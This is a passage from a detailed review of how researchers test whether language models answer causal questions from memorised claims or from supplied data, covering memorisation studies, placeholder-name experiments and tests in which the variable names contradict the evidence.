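Deleting the table from the prompt does not fully withhold the data, because the model has sometimes memorised them. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tables by asking them to continue the opening rows and, separately, to supply rows from elsewhere in the file. Both models had memorised several popular tables almost completely, GPT-4 somewhat more thoroughly, but showed no sign of having memorised tables that were new to them. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4 predicted who survived the *Titanic* with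 98% accuracy, which the paper attributes to memory, and both models did markedly worse on tables they had apparently never seen. The models also predicted well on a table from the credit-scoring company FICO, despite showing little sign of having memorised it. The task may have been easy, or the memorisation tests may not have been sensitive enough.

A published finding's citation count may predict whether a model has memorised it better than its publication date does. *AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark built from published biological screens, found that Gemini 3 Pro did worse on recent screens. Citation counts explained most of this decline, as we would expect if the model's training data contained more about famous experiments. But the leading models kept their advantage over other methods on the newest screens, so memorisation probably doesn't explain all of their performance.

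### Knowing a direction and knowing a size

A model's training text can contain the sentence "Smoking raises mortality" thousands of times. A specific estimate, such as "Smoking raised twenty-year mortality by 5 points among the women of Whickham", is much rarer, and the figure would be different in another town. A model may therefore recall the direction of an effect reliably but be hardly able to recall its size.

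Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested memory for a related kind of number, the rates at which things occur in a population. From ten large datasets on the United States they built 169 tasks, such as giving the share of people of a certain age who have ever used marijuana. They elicited the rates in two ways, either by asking the question as if about one person and reading off the probability of each answer, or by asking for the percentage directly. Their score compares the model's average error with that of an ignorant guess:

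$$\text{score} = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{model's error}}{\text{error of the ignorant guess}},\ 0\right)$$

The ignorant guess gives every answer the same probability. For tasks that combine several characteristics, such as age, sex and income, a second ignorant guess gives everyone the more common answer, and the better of the two guesses is scored as zero. When asked for percentages directly, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) scored 41 on tasks with one characteristic and 33 on tasks with several. The other method gave 22 and 17. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a subset of the harder tasks, but no model clearly beat the 46 that giving everyone the national average would have scored there. Web search didn't help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored zero.

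Plečko and colleagues conclude that the models' causal knowledge must be limited too. They rely on the converse side of the theorem about levels of causal question, which is that causal assumptions do not determine the effects of interventions without the right observational distribution. They write that if a model's rates are wrong, "no guarantees can be provided" for its causal inferences.

This is correct as a statement about calculation, because anyone who adjusts for age using misremembered death rates will usually get the wrong effect. The broader conclusion also follows in one sense. Complete knowledge of interventions includes knowing what happens when nobody intervenes, so a model that gets the ordinary rates wrong cannot have complete knowledge.

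But a model can state an effect correctly without calculating it. If a medical journal reports that a drug cut deaths by 3 percentage points in a randomised trial, a reader can remember the 3 points and forget both death rates. Recalling which variable causes the other requires even less, and GPT-4 got 96% of the Tübingen directions right without any data in the prompt. The theorem limits what can be derived from a distribution and a graph, but Zečević and colleagues point out that text already contains causal facts. Plečko and colleagues say they did not investigate whether models have correct causal knowledge.

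Their score also isn't designed to detect knowledge of differences between groups. Suppose 10% of younger people and 30% of older people have some condition, and the two groups are equally large. A model that answers 20% and 40% has the difference exactly right but is 10 points out in each group. Guessing "no" for everyone is out by 10 and 30 points, an average of 20. The model's average error is half that, so it scores 50. Giving the overall average of 20% for both groups is also out by 10 points each time and scores 50, although it contains no information about the difference.

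A better way to test causal memory is to ask for the effects directly. In *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the correct causal graph and descriptions of the variables and their ranges, but no data, and asked for a linear equation for each effect. The test covers seven published graphs, on subjects including household spending, food security and share prices, and compares the models' coefficients with the published ones.

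One of their main measures compares only the relative sizes of the coefficients for several causes of the same effect. If the published coefficients are 3 and 4, a model that answers 6 and 8 is at a distance of 0, and one that answers 4 and 3 is at a distance of about 0.28. Results were uneven even on this lenient measure. GPT-5.4's distance was 0.11 on food security but 1.96 on household spending, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 1.00. The three larger models also gave different coefficients when Yamaoka and colleagues repeated the same prompt 25 times at the least random setting. Some scores improved when they changed the units in one graph from micromolar to nanomolar, although the coefficient between a cause and its effect should stay the same if both are in the new unit.

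Researchers estimated the published coefficients by fitting statistical models to particular datasets, so the coefficients may differ from the true effects. A language model could have learned the usual size of an effect and still miss the figure from one sample. This is useful for testing whether a model uses its data, because a model without the invented smoking table has no basis for answering −7.

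## Replacing meaningful variable names with placeholders

Unlike the names-only baseline, which removes the data, a placeholder test keeps the data and replaces each meaningful variable name with one that has no meaning, such as X1 or a random string. The numbers and the correct answer stay the same, so a model that works only from the data should do equally well on both versions.

In the invented smoking table, the columns "age", "smoked" and "died" would become X1, X2 and X3. The prompt would still say that X1 is the only confounder, and it would ask by how many percentage points X2 changed the probability of X3 in the population the table describes. The correct answer would still be −7. The entries need new labels too, because values such as "younger" and "older" would reveal what X1 means. Units, titles and remarks that give away the subject also have to be replaced or removed. Everything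 else has to stay the same, including the counts, the assumptions and the order of the columns, because otherwise a change in the model's answer could come from something other than the renaming.

The usual measure is the name gap:

$$\text{name gap} = \text{accuracy with meaningful names} - \text{accuracy with placeholders}$$

The gap between accuracy with names and accuracy with placeholders equals the share of questions that the model gets right only with names, minus the share it gets right only with placeholders. Suppose a model gets 12 of 100 questions right only with names and 4 right only with placeholders. The gap is 8 points, but the replacement changed 16 results, so both shares are worth reporting.

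### CLadder and the Caliper experiment

CLadder (Jin and colleagues, 2023) is a set of about 10,000 yes/no questions covering all three levels of causal question. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes how a program generates them. The program takes a small causal graph of binary variables, chooses a question, calculates the answer, and uses a template to put the graph and the question into English. The questions give probabilities instead of raw records, so a model doesn't have to analyse a table.

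The ordinary version of CLadder uses familiar variables such as smoking and cancer, a nonsense version uses invented words, and an anti-commonsense version puts familiar words in relationships that defy common sense. *CounterBench* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 did about equally well on the ordinary and anti-commonsense versions of the counterfactual questions. In the original tests, GPT-4 got 62% of CLadder questions right and the first version of Meta's Llama got 44%.

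In *Caliper*, published in June 2026, Yu and Zhou replaced variable names automatically. Their program finds the names using the list of variables that CLadder stores with each question. It numbers the variables in order of appearance and replaces each name, including its plural and other forms ("wife" and "wives"). It replaces the longest names first so that "tar deposit" becomes a single placeholder. The rest of the sentence, including numbers and causal verbs, stays the same.

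In one question, the probability that an alarm rings is 42% for people who do not drink coffee and 66% for people who do. The model has to answer "Will drinking coffee increase the chance of ringing alarm?", and the correct answer is yes. The program replaces "alarm" with X1 and "drinking" with X2, so the question becomes "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?" Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from Alibaba, answered yes to the original with near certainty, but no to the new version with only 55% confidence.

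Yu and Zhou gave five small models 1,500 questions from the ordinary version, 500 from each level. These are the average accuracies, with gaps calculated before rounding:

| Questions | With names | With placeholders | Name gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% | +7.6 |
| of which: average treatment effect | 72.0% | 61.3% | +10.7 |
| of which: bias from selecting on a common effect | 58.5% | 50.8% | +7.7 |
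| of which: adjustment for confounders | 53.1% | 48.3% | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | +2.7 |

Questions about average treatment effects account for about three fifths of the gap on intervention questions. They ask whether one thing makes another more likely, a kind of claim a model could have read, so the pattern fits mimicry. All five models had a gap on intervention questions. The 95% interval around the average gap, 6.4 to 8.8 points, comes from resampling the five models. It understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for all five answering the same 500 questions. A follow-up paper, *Vernier* (Yu, 2026), used larger samples of CLadder questions and found gaps whose intervals included zero. Those samples apparently mixed all three levels, which would dilute a gap found mainly at one of them.

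Larger models did not have clearly smaller gaps. The gap on intervention questions averaged 6.7 points across nine models with 70 billion parameters or more, ranging from −0.8 for Hermes 3 to 10.2 for DeepSeek-V3. The most recent of the nine, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, had gaps of 5.0 to 9.8 points.

The gap varied much more by topic, from 21.3 points for questions about vaccines to −8.8 for water, with smoking at 12.1 and tax at −1.7. Yu and Zhou attribute this to memorised causal claims, which they expect to be stronger for vaccines than for water. But they didn't separately measure how familiar each claim was, and familiarity doesn't easily explain why candles and penguins both had gaps of 18.5 points, well above smoking.

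When Yu and Zhou repeated the test on CLadder's nonsense version, the average gap on intervention questions was almost exactly zero. This suggests that swapping one meaningless word for another does little harm, but a model that always answers no has a gap of zero whatever the names are, and Qwen2.5-7B answered no to all of these questions. Mistral-7B answered yes to 92% of them, and the other three models scored close to chance.

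### Whether the models could have answered without names

*Caliper* concludes that current models show "little evidence of structural causal reasoning" without meaningful names, but this is hard to judge from the accuracy figures. On intervention questions with meaningful names, the small models scored only 11.8 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and they lost about two thirds of that advantage with placeholders. On association questions, they were at chance even with meaningful names. Yu and Zhou treat the lack of a drop there as evidence that placeholders do not simply make every question harder, but accuracy already at chance would not drop even if they did.

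The models did badly partly because they had to answer at once. An association question that Yu prints in *Vernier* says that 77% of husbands set an alarm, which rings with probability 76% if they do and 26% if they don't. It asks whether the alarm is less likely to ring than to stay silent. The probability that it rings is

$$0.77 \times 0.76 + 0.23 \times 0.26 \approx 0.645$$

so the answer is no. Most people would want to write that down, but the main experiment scored only the first word of the response. This is a long way from how anyone uses a model to analyse data.

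Yu and Zhou also tried three other prompts on the small models. Asking for five written steps, including the arrows of the graph, cut the average gap on intervention questions from 7.0 to 3.8 points, because accuracy fell on both versions but fell further with names. Giving five sample questions with answers cut the gap to 1.4 points, again partly because several models got worse with names. Qwen2.5-14B was an exception, getting 72.2% of the placeholder questions right with the samples, compared with 64.0% of the questions with names and no samples.

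The remaining prompt, a four-step prompt from the original CLadder work, left 48.1% of responses without a readable yes or no. Yu and Zhou infer that it does not suit small models, but they capped those responses at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), half the limit for the five-step prompt, so many may have stopped before reaching an answer. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained to reason before it answers, had a gap of 3.2 points, about half the average for the other large models, although roughly a fifth of its responses also lacked a readable answer.

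A more serious problem is that the questions may not have determined an answer once the names were gone. Yu and Zhou say that the causal graph is still present after the replacement, but none of the three examples they print states it. One of those examples concerns patients, a drug treatment, sisters and cholesterol:

| | Not assigned the treatment | Assigned the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Has a sister | 48% | 8% |
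| Has low cholesterol | 71% | 76% |

The question is whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol, and the correct answer is no. The numbers support this if the treatment is unrelated to any confounder and affects cholesterol only by changing who has a sister. In that strange world, a 40-point fall in sisters produces a 5-point rise in low cholesterol, so the effect of having a sister is

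$$\frac{76\% - 71\%}{8\% - 48\%} = \frac{5}{-40} = -0.125$$

or a fall of 12.5 points. Nothing in the printed question says that the treatment works only in this way. With names, a model can answer no because the idea is absurd. With placeholders and no stated graph, the effect is not identifiable, and neither a person nor a model could do better than guess. If the models saw the questions as printed, some of the gap measures the loss of causal assumptions that a human analyst would also take from the names.

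The coffee question has a smaller defect. The sentences with the probabilities still use "drink coffee", but the question uses "X2 coffee", and the reader has to work out that these mean the same thing. Yu and Zhou acknowledge that their program sometimes damages the grammar. They argue that this cannot be the main cause of the gap, because the gap disappears on the nonsense version. But invented nouns are presumably easier to replace cleanly than verbs such as "drinking", so the comparison doesn't rule out damaged grammar as the main cause.

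Placeholders also lower accuracy on tasks where there is no causal claim to recall. When Yu replaced the object names in 100 logic puzzles with placeholders, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 9 points. On a set of only 20 puzzles about coloured objects, two models lost 20 and 45 points. The loss on CLadder may therefore come partly from a general difficulty keeping track of X1, X2 and X3.

Some evidence suggests that models can use the information left in the placeholder versions. Qwen2.5-14B answered 74.8% of the questions about average treatment effects correctly with placeholders and no samples, only 3.1 points less than with names. Yu also trained Qwen2.5-7B further on CLadder questions in both versions, and its accuracy with placeholders rose from 54.5% to 89.3% on 200 new questions. The model may have learned which graph goes with which CLadder template, so this does not prove causal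 reasoning, but it does make it less likely that the names were necessary. *Caliper* establishes that meaningful names help these models give quick answers, but not that they help because the models repeat causal claims.

### Questions that need their nouns

Yu and Zhou found much larger gaps on CRASS and e-CARE, two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday causes and consequences. Neither set lists its variables, so the program replaced every noun. For the nine large models, average accuracy fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE.

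*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from CRASS in which a woman opens a treasure chest, and the question is what would have happened if she had not. The right answer is that the chest would have remained closed. A reader could still find it if placeholders replaced the nouns, because "opened" and "closed" are enough. But if a question asked what would have happened if a man had dropped a pillow on the floor instead of a glass, placeholders would turn the pillow into X3 and the glass into X2, and a reader couldn't tell whether X3 would have broken.

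Questions like this supply no data, so a model can only answer them by using what it knows about pillows and glasses, which is not mimicry. Yu and Zhou also report that models were more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one when more of a question's nouns were replaced. On e-CARE, this happened 20.9% of the time with up to two nouns replaced and 36.9% with eight or more. They read this as more evidence that models rely on words, but we would also expect it if the replacement removed information needed to answer the questions.

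Research on computer code faces the same difficulty. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) points out that a fall in accuracy after renaming could reflect lost information as easily as too much reliance on names. In a control test limited to cases where the surrounding code is enough to determine a variable's data type, renaming the variable changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, less than in the main tests. A causal test can apply the same restriction by using only questions whose answers are identifiable from what remains after the replacement.

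### Comparing the result with the data alone

A name gap is easier to interpret alongside the score of a method that never uses the names. Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*, provide one. Their system, MosaCD, does causal discovery with a mixture of statistics and a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Statistical tests decide which variables have a link, the model suggests a direction for some of the links, and a set of rules works out what those directions imply for the others. Lyu and colleagues replaced the variable names with randomly assigned names of animals, colours or atoms, and compared the F1 scores with those of the same rules without a language model:

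| Graph | Real names | Random names | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Insurance | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Hepar2 (liver disease) | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Meaningful names raised the score by between 0.22 and 0.36, and without them the system did about as well as the data allowed. Replacing only some of the names had a smaller effect. In a separate test that made 40% of the names and descriptions uninformative, F1 was 0.81 on Asia and 0.60 on Hepar2.

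MosaCD has a large name gap even though it uses the data whether or not the names are real. A gap therefore shows that the names helped, but not that the data went unused. The score with placeholders is better evidence of whether the data was used, provided it is clearly above chance. The statistical part of MosaCD handles most of the data analysis, so the experiment provides little evidence about what GPT-4o-mini would have done if given a data table itself. Lyu and colleagues are right not to attribute the drop in score to memorised benchmarks, since random names make ordinary medical knowledge useless too.

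With placeholder names, some rival systems did worse than methods that use the data alone. One that asks the language model to put the variables in causal order fell from 0.93 to 0.54 on Asia and from 0.70 to 0.25 on Hepar2. The model apparently kept ordering variables it had no information about, which made the results worse. MosaCD asks about each link several times with the options in different orders, discards inconsistent answers, and lets the model answer "undecided", which probably explains why the placeholders harmed its results less.

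The lack of a gap does not rule out mimicry either. In the invented smoking table, the names point to the wrong answer, so a model that relies on them should do better with placeholders and have a negative gap. If a test mixes such tables with ordinary ones, the positive and negative gaps can cancel out.

### Choosing placeholders that give nothing away

Single-letter placeholders can hint at the causal direction. Textbooks often use X for a cause and Y for its effect, so a model could guess the direction from the letters. Numbers can also give it away. *Caliper* numbers the variables in order of appearance, so if the text usually mentions causes first, X1 will usually be a cause. Assigning the numbers at random prevents this. A tester should also check that the placeholders are not the published labels, as X1 and X2 would be for KaPatel and colleagues' chemical plant.

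Random strings avoid these problems, but they are harder to read and to tell apart. Names of animals or colours are easy to read, but they still have meanings. A model that sees variables called "fox" and "rabbit" may answer as if the foxes affect the rabbits. Lyu and colleagues used three kinds of name, with five random assignments of each, so that accidental hints would tend to average out. Using several kinds is also sensible because a model's performance can depend on the style of the placeholder. Yu trained Qwen2.5-14B on both versions of CLadder, but it still did poorly with placeholders of the form VAR_A and VAR_B.

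Replacing variable names with synonyms hides less than replacing them with placeholders. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, wanted language models to use general knowledge without recognising the benchmark. They had Claude Opus 4.6 rename the variables in 26 published networks, changing "asia" to "endemic_travel", for example. They then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how easily someone could identify each network, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (identifiable with high confidence).

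Four well-known networks, Alarm, Child, Hailfinder and Sachs, scored 9 from the disguised names alone. Claude recognised Alarm partly because it has 37 variables, several about the heart, and for the best-known networks it also matched the disguised names to the originals. The average score over all 26 networks was 6.2 with the real names and 5.1 with the disguised ones, so the disguise helped only a little. It worked best on less famous networks such as Mildew, which fell from 7 to 2.

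These ratings are a language model's judgements and are noisy. The score for Barley, a network about crop yields, rose from 4 to 8 when its variables were disguised. Claude Opus 4.5 was also looking for a match and is more capable than the three models that drew the graphs in the study, so those models may have recognised fewer networks. Kitson and Constantinou found almost no relation between the ratings and how much the language models improved on the statistical methods, which suggests that the improvement did not come mainly from recognition. Still, empty placeholders would not hide the number of variables or the number of values each can take. Kitson and Constantinou suggest leaving some variables out, and using a newly simulated table avoids the problem altogether.

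### Following a causal graph with random names

Models can do well without familiar names when the prompt states the causal graph. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models short descriptions of two independent causes of one effect and asked for probabilities from 0 to 100. Some descriptions were about the economy, the weather or society. In others, the variables were random ten-character strings, as in "High u8jzPde0Ig causes weak epfJBd0Kh8". They also varied whether the prompt contained irrelevant text and whether the model reasoned step by step or answered directly, for eight conditions in all.

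The descriptions give no base rates or strengths, so there are no correct answers and no name gap in the usual sense. Dettki and colleagues looked instead at whether the pattern of answers changed. One thing they measured was how far a model, told that the effect has occurred, lowers its estimate of one cause on learning that the other is present, as with the sprinkler and rain on a day when the pavement is wet. With C₁ and C₂ for the causes and E for the effect, the measure is

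$$P(C_1 = 1 \mid E = 1, C_2 = 0) - P(C_1 = 1 \mid E = 1, C_2 = 1)$$

The difference was about 0.1 for the 48 students in the human comparison group and much larger for most models. If the causes are strong, the graph implies that the difference should be large. Most models also treated the two causes as independent when given no information about the effect, whereas the students tended to treat one cause as evidence for the other.

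Dettki and colleagues then fitted a small formula to each model's answers. When both causes are present, it gives the probability that the effect does not occur as

$$(1 - m_1) \times (1 - m_2) \times (1 - b)$$

Here b is the probability of the effect when neither cause is present, and m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes. If a cause is absent, its factor drops out. If b is 0.1 and both strengths are 0.8, the effect has a probability of 10% with no cause, 82% with one and about 96% with both. A model that ignores the names should give similar values for the weather and for random strings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly unchanged across all eight conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, was much less consistent when it answered directly. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of this variation and helped many of the other models too.

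This is good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not need familiar names to reason about causes, at least in graphs of three variables. The prompts stated the causal relationships in words, so the models did not have to infer them from a table of data. The students saw only the meaningful names, so it is unknown whether people would be as consistent as Gemini 2.5 Pro with names like "u8jzPde0Ig".

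## Attaching names that contradict the evidence

A contradiction test keeps the familiar variable names but attaches them to evidence for the opposite claim, so that recall and analysis lead to different answers. Its results are easier to interpret than those of a placeholder test, which removes whatever the names suggest. When accuracy falls with placeholders, the model may have been reciting a claim that the names prompted, or it may have lost information that is useful for the analysis. A contradiction test keeps the names, so a model that gives the familiar answer has gone against the evidence it was given.

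The invented smoking table already works this way, since smoking lowers mortality by 7 points in it. But a model could answer "lowers" for a poor reason, such as suspecting a trick question. A tester can guard against this by varying the names and the numbers separately. Exchanging the smokers' counts with the non-smokers' turns −7 into +7, and calling the treatment "exercised regularly" instead of "smoked" reverses the familiar claim while leaving the numbers alone. That gives four versions:

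| Name of the treatment | Effect in the table | Answer from the name | Answer from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoked | −7 points | raises mortality | lowers mortality |
| Smoked | +7 points | raises mortality | raises mortality |
| Exercised regularly | −7 points | lowers mortality | lowers mortality |
| Exercised regularly | +7 points | lowers mortality | raises mortality |

A model that works from the data changes its answer when the numbers change, but not when only the name changes. The question should still ask for a number, not just a direction, because the raw association and the adjusted effect have the same sign in all four versions.

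### One drink with two names

Du and colleagues used this four-part design in a small demonstration that accompanies their benchmark, CausalPitfalls. They simulated two datasets of 200 records each, with columns for consumption of a drink, a health outcome, health awareness and lifestyle. The drink improved health in one dataset and damaged it in the other. Health awareness and lifestyle influenced both consumption and health, so they were confounders. Each dataset appeared once with the drink called "HealthPlus" and once with it called "UltraSugar", and three models had to judge from the data alone whether the drink was beneficial or harmful:

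| Name | True effect | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial |
| UltraSugar | beneficial | harmful | harmful | beneficial |
| HealthPlus | harmful | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial |
| UltraSugar | harmful | harmful | harmful | beneficial |

All three models got two of the four cases right, so their accuracy is identical, but they did not behave identically. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the name every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "beneficial" every time, which matches neither the name nor the true effect. Two simple differences separate these patterns:

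$$\text{name effect} = P(\text{"beneficial"} \mid \text{HealthPlus}) - P(\text{"beneficial"} \mid \text{UltraSugar})$$

$$\text{data effect} = P(\text{"beneficial"} \mid \text{drink helps}) - P(\text{"beneficial"} \mid \text{drink harms})$$

A perfect analyst would have a name effect of 0 and a data effect of 1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had a name effect of 1 and a data effect of 0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 0 for both.

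Claude's answers may have come from the data. If health-conscious people drank more of the product and were healthier anyway, its drinkers could look healthier in both datasets. A model that compared drinkers with non-drinkers without adjusting for health-consciousness would then answer "beneficial" all four times. Du and colleagues do not report the raw associations, so we cannot tell whether Claude made this mistake or just favoured positive answers.

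The test has only four cases per model, and Du and colleagues report no repeated runs. A model that tossed a coin for each answer would match all four names once in 16 attempts, and the chance that at least two of three such models would do so is about 1%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result gives little indication of how often these models would follow the name with other products or larger samples. Du and colleagues also do not state how large the simulated effects were. A name like "UltraSugar" is weak evidence about what is in the bottle, and an analyst might reasonably give it some weight if the 200 records were ambiguous.

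In another of their examples, the data contradict a familiar story instead of a familiar name. They showed models the success rates of men and women who applied for research grants in the Netherlands, and asked whether the figures revealed bias in favour of men. Every model they tested either blamed the raw difference on gender or brought up Simpson's paradox. Neither explanation fits the data. Women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive disciplines, as Simpson's paradox would require, and the differences within disciplines were about what chance would produce. One discipline, medical sciences, showed a significant difference on its own, but an occasional result like that can be expected when many disciplines are tested.

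Bringing up Simpson's paradox here looks like applying the Whickham lesson by rote. The models that blamed gender may have done something simpler and read the raw difference off the table.

### Moving the numbers to other names

Cai and colleagues contradicted the names in real data. They arranged the variables of each of their nine datasets in causal order, causes before effects, and then reversed the order while keeping the numbers themselves unchanged. Their description is brief, but they appear to have moved whole columns of numbers from one name to another. For altitude and temperature, the altitude readings would go under "temperature" and the temperature readings under "altitude". They scored the models' answers against the original graph, which the names suggest, and against the reversed graph, which the numbers are supposed to support. These are the F1 scores averaged over the nine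 datasets:

| Model | Original data, original graph | Reversed data, original graph | Reversed data, reversed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Claude 2 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

Reversing the data barely changed how well the answers matched the original graph. Cai and colleagues conclude that the models' answers came largely from the variable names rather than the numbers.

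The scores against the reversed graph are harder to trust. On a cement-strength dataset, the published error rates imply that 97% of the arrows GPT-4 Turbo proposed were in the original graph and 85% were in the reversed one. If the reversed graph is the original with every arrow flipped, no arrow can be in both, so the two percentages cannot describe the same answers. Either they come from separate runs or the reversed graph is not an exact reversal of the original.

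The reversed graph may also not have been the right answer. Suppose altitude affects both temperature and air pressure. Swapping the numbers for altitude and pressure produces data in which "pressure" affects "temperature" and "altitude". Reversing the original arrows instead produces a graph in which temperature and pressure both affect altitude. The two graphs share only the arrow from pressure to altitude, and the description doesn't make clear which kind Cai and colleagues used. This doesn't affect the comparison with the original graph, which is the more informative half of the experiment.

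A bigger problem is that the new directions may not have been recoverable from the numbers. Cai and colleagues ran three standard causal discovery algorithms, which never use the names, on the original datasets. The best, a version of LiNGAM, had an average F1 of 0.30, and on some datasets the algorithms found no correct arrows. Moving the numbers to other names adds no information, so the reversed datasets would have been just as difficult. On most of them, a model that relied on the names was ignoring evidence that hardly favoured any direction.

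The exception is the dataset on family heights, where two of the three algorithms recovered the graph exactly. With the data reversed, GPT-4 Turbo still scored 1.00 against the original graph, and Claude 2 scored 0.88. This is the strongest result in the experiment, but it doesn't show that the models inferred a different graph from the data and then favoured the names. GPT-4 Turbo had scored only 0.25 on the same dataset with made-up names such as "bryoto", so it probably couldn't work out the graph from a printed table, whatever the names. Moving data between columns can also produce implausible values, such as a column called "height" that contains only zeros and ones. A sensible reader might conclude that someone had mislabelled the columns, and so answer from the names.

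The simulated heights, in which the father's height depends on the child's, avoid both problems because the values look ordinary and the direction is recoverable. LiNGAM found the direction in all 20 runs, GPT-4 Turbo in four and Claude 2 in none. Guessing would have found it in about ten. Claude 2 therefore almost certainly took its answer from the names. Cai and colleagues also added instructions for LiNGAM to the prompt. The instructions barely helped either model, but they relied on the correlation check, which can never find a direction.

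### Stories that contradict common knowledge

A model can use evidence given in words without calculating anything, so if it gives the familiar answer, difficult arithmetic can't be the reason. For *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) wrote short stories around chains of events and asked models whether one event caused another, directly or indirectly.

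For their synthetic stories, Yamin and colleagues had a language model supply pairs of events in which the second is the opposite of what the first usually causes, such as a stressful job and increased happiness, or lack of sleep and improved cognitive function. They put the first events of these pairs in the first half of a causal chain and the second events in the second half. In the resulting chain, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, then increased happiness, then improved cognitive function. The job leads to happiness in the story because the lost sleep makes the character euphoric, but a model that answers from common knowledge will say that it does not.

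GPT-4o did well on stories that agreed with common knowledge and badly on those that contradicted it, and the contradiction did more harm when the causal chains were longer. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor giving examples of correct answers fixed this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did badly. The smaller Llama 3.1 models coped better with contradiction than either of them. Yamin and colleagues suggest this may be because the smaller models had learned less that could interfere.

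The other stories came from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims extracted from web pages. For what they call semi-synthetic stories, Yamin and colleagues had GPT-4o write a sentence or two for each link in a chain of CauseNet claims. For the real-world stories, they joined up the original sentences. To find contradictions, they asked the model beforehand whether each cause typically had the effect in question and whether such an effect would be atypical. About 5% of the relations went against the model's own view, including one from streambank erosion to higher prices. GPT-4o then answered questions about 100 stories with such relations and 100 without:

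| Stories and method | Agrees with the model's view | Contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-synthetic, direct question | 99.8% | 67.2% |
| Semi-synthetic, step-by-step reasoning | 99.6% | 73.1% |
| Semi-synthetic, extracted graph | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Real-world, direct question | 90.9% | 52.1% |
| Real-world, step-by-step reasoning | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| Real-world, extracted graph | 97.9% | 93.2% |

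GPT-4o's accuracy on direct questions still fell by 33 to 39 points, even though the prompts referred to a "hypothetical narrative" and asked what was true according to it. The contradictions are milder than in the synthetic stories, because erosion raising prices is only unusual, whereas lack of sleep improving the mind is the reverse of the normal effect.

Some of the "wrong" answers on the real-world stories may be defensible. One story says that fatigue causes accidents in mines and factories, then that "these accidents" are the leading cause of injury in the country for people aged 1 to 34. The sentences come from different sources and clearly concern different accidents. Another chain runs from higher prices through reduced demand to lower prices, and a careful reader might hesitate to agree that higher prices cause lower ones. Yamin and colleagues had graduate students reconstruct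 the chains, and both readers of a story got its chain exactly right at least 97% of the time. This confirms that the intended chain was clear, but it doesn't show how the students would have answered the yes-or-no questions.

For the extracted-graph method, GPT-4o wrote out the causal chain of the whole story, and Yamin and colleagues answered each question by following the arrows, without querying the model again. The large gain shows that GPT-4o could often understand the story well enough to report a relation correctly as part of a chain, yet deny the same relation when asked about it directly.

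Part of the gain, however, comes from the form of the answer. The prompt for the CauseNet stories listed all the events and required a single chain containing them all. Any two events in such a chain are causally connected, so the model could not answer that the two were unrelated, as it would have based on common knowledge. Every story in the contradiction test also mentioned causes before effects, so listing the events in the order they appeared would have earned a perfect score.

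A separate test of narration order partly answers this objection. Yamin and colleagues told some stories backwards. For example, one begins with a charity fundraiser, explains that a wine tasting made it possible, and then traces the wine tasting to an art exhibition. GPT-4o's direct answers were much less accurate on these stories because it tended to treat whichever event came first as the cause. In the synthetic test, the graphs it extracted were as accurate for backward stories as for forward ones, so it was identifying the direction of each link and not only copying the order. But when Yamin and colleagues gave the model its own graph along with the story and asked again, the graphs' advantage over direct answers on backward stories disappeared. Tests of mimicry should therefore avoid stories that both contradict common knowledge and run backwards, since either could explain a wrong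 answer.

GPT-5 Thinking, the most recent model in the study, closed the gap between forward and backward stories and did much better than the older models on stories that contradicted common knowledge. Yamin and colleagues credit its ability to reason, which is plausible, since size alone had not helped. They also take its occasional mistakes on forward stories as a sign of real reasoning, because the older models often scored perfectly there by following the order of the story. That inference is weak, as a model can make mistakes for many reasons.

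Given the GPT-5 result, the older tests are weaker evidence about current systems. The drink-label test used models from 2024, and the reversed-data test used models from 2023 that had to answer with only a list of arrows. None of these models had been trained, as GPT-5 Thinking was, to work through a problem before answering. Their failures show that names can override evidence, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in late-2026 models.

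### Interventions that cancel a familiar effect

In their intervention study, Kasetty and colleagues use prompts that contradict familiar causal facts. A prompt might list "altitude causes temperature" as the only causal relationship in a system, then add that someone sets the temperature from outside the system. Altitude no longer affects temperature in that system, but a model that repeats the familiar fact will say that it does.

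An answer counted as correct only if the model also gave the right answer about the same relationship before the intervention, so a model could not score well by always answering no. A model that relied only on recall would score zero on a familiar relationship that the intervention cuts, because it would answer yes both times.

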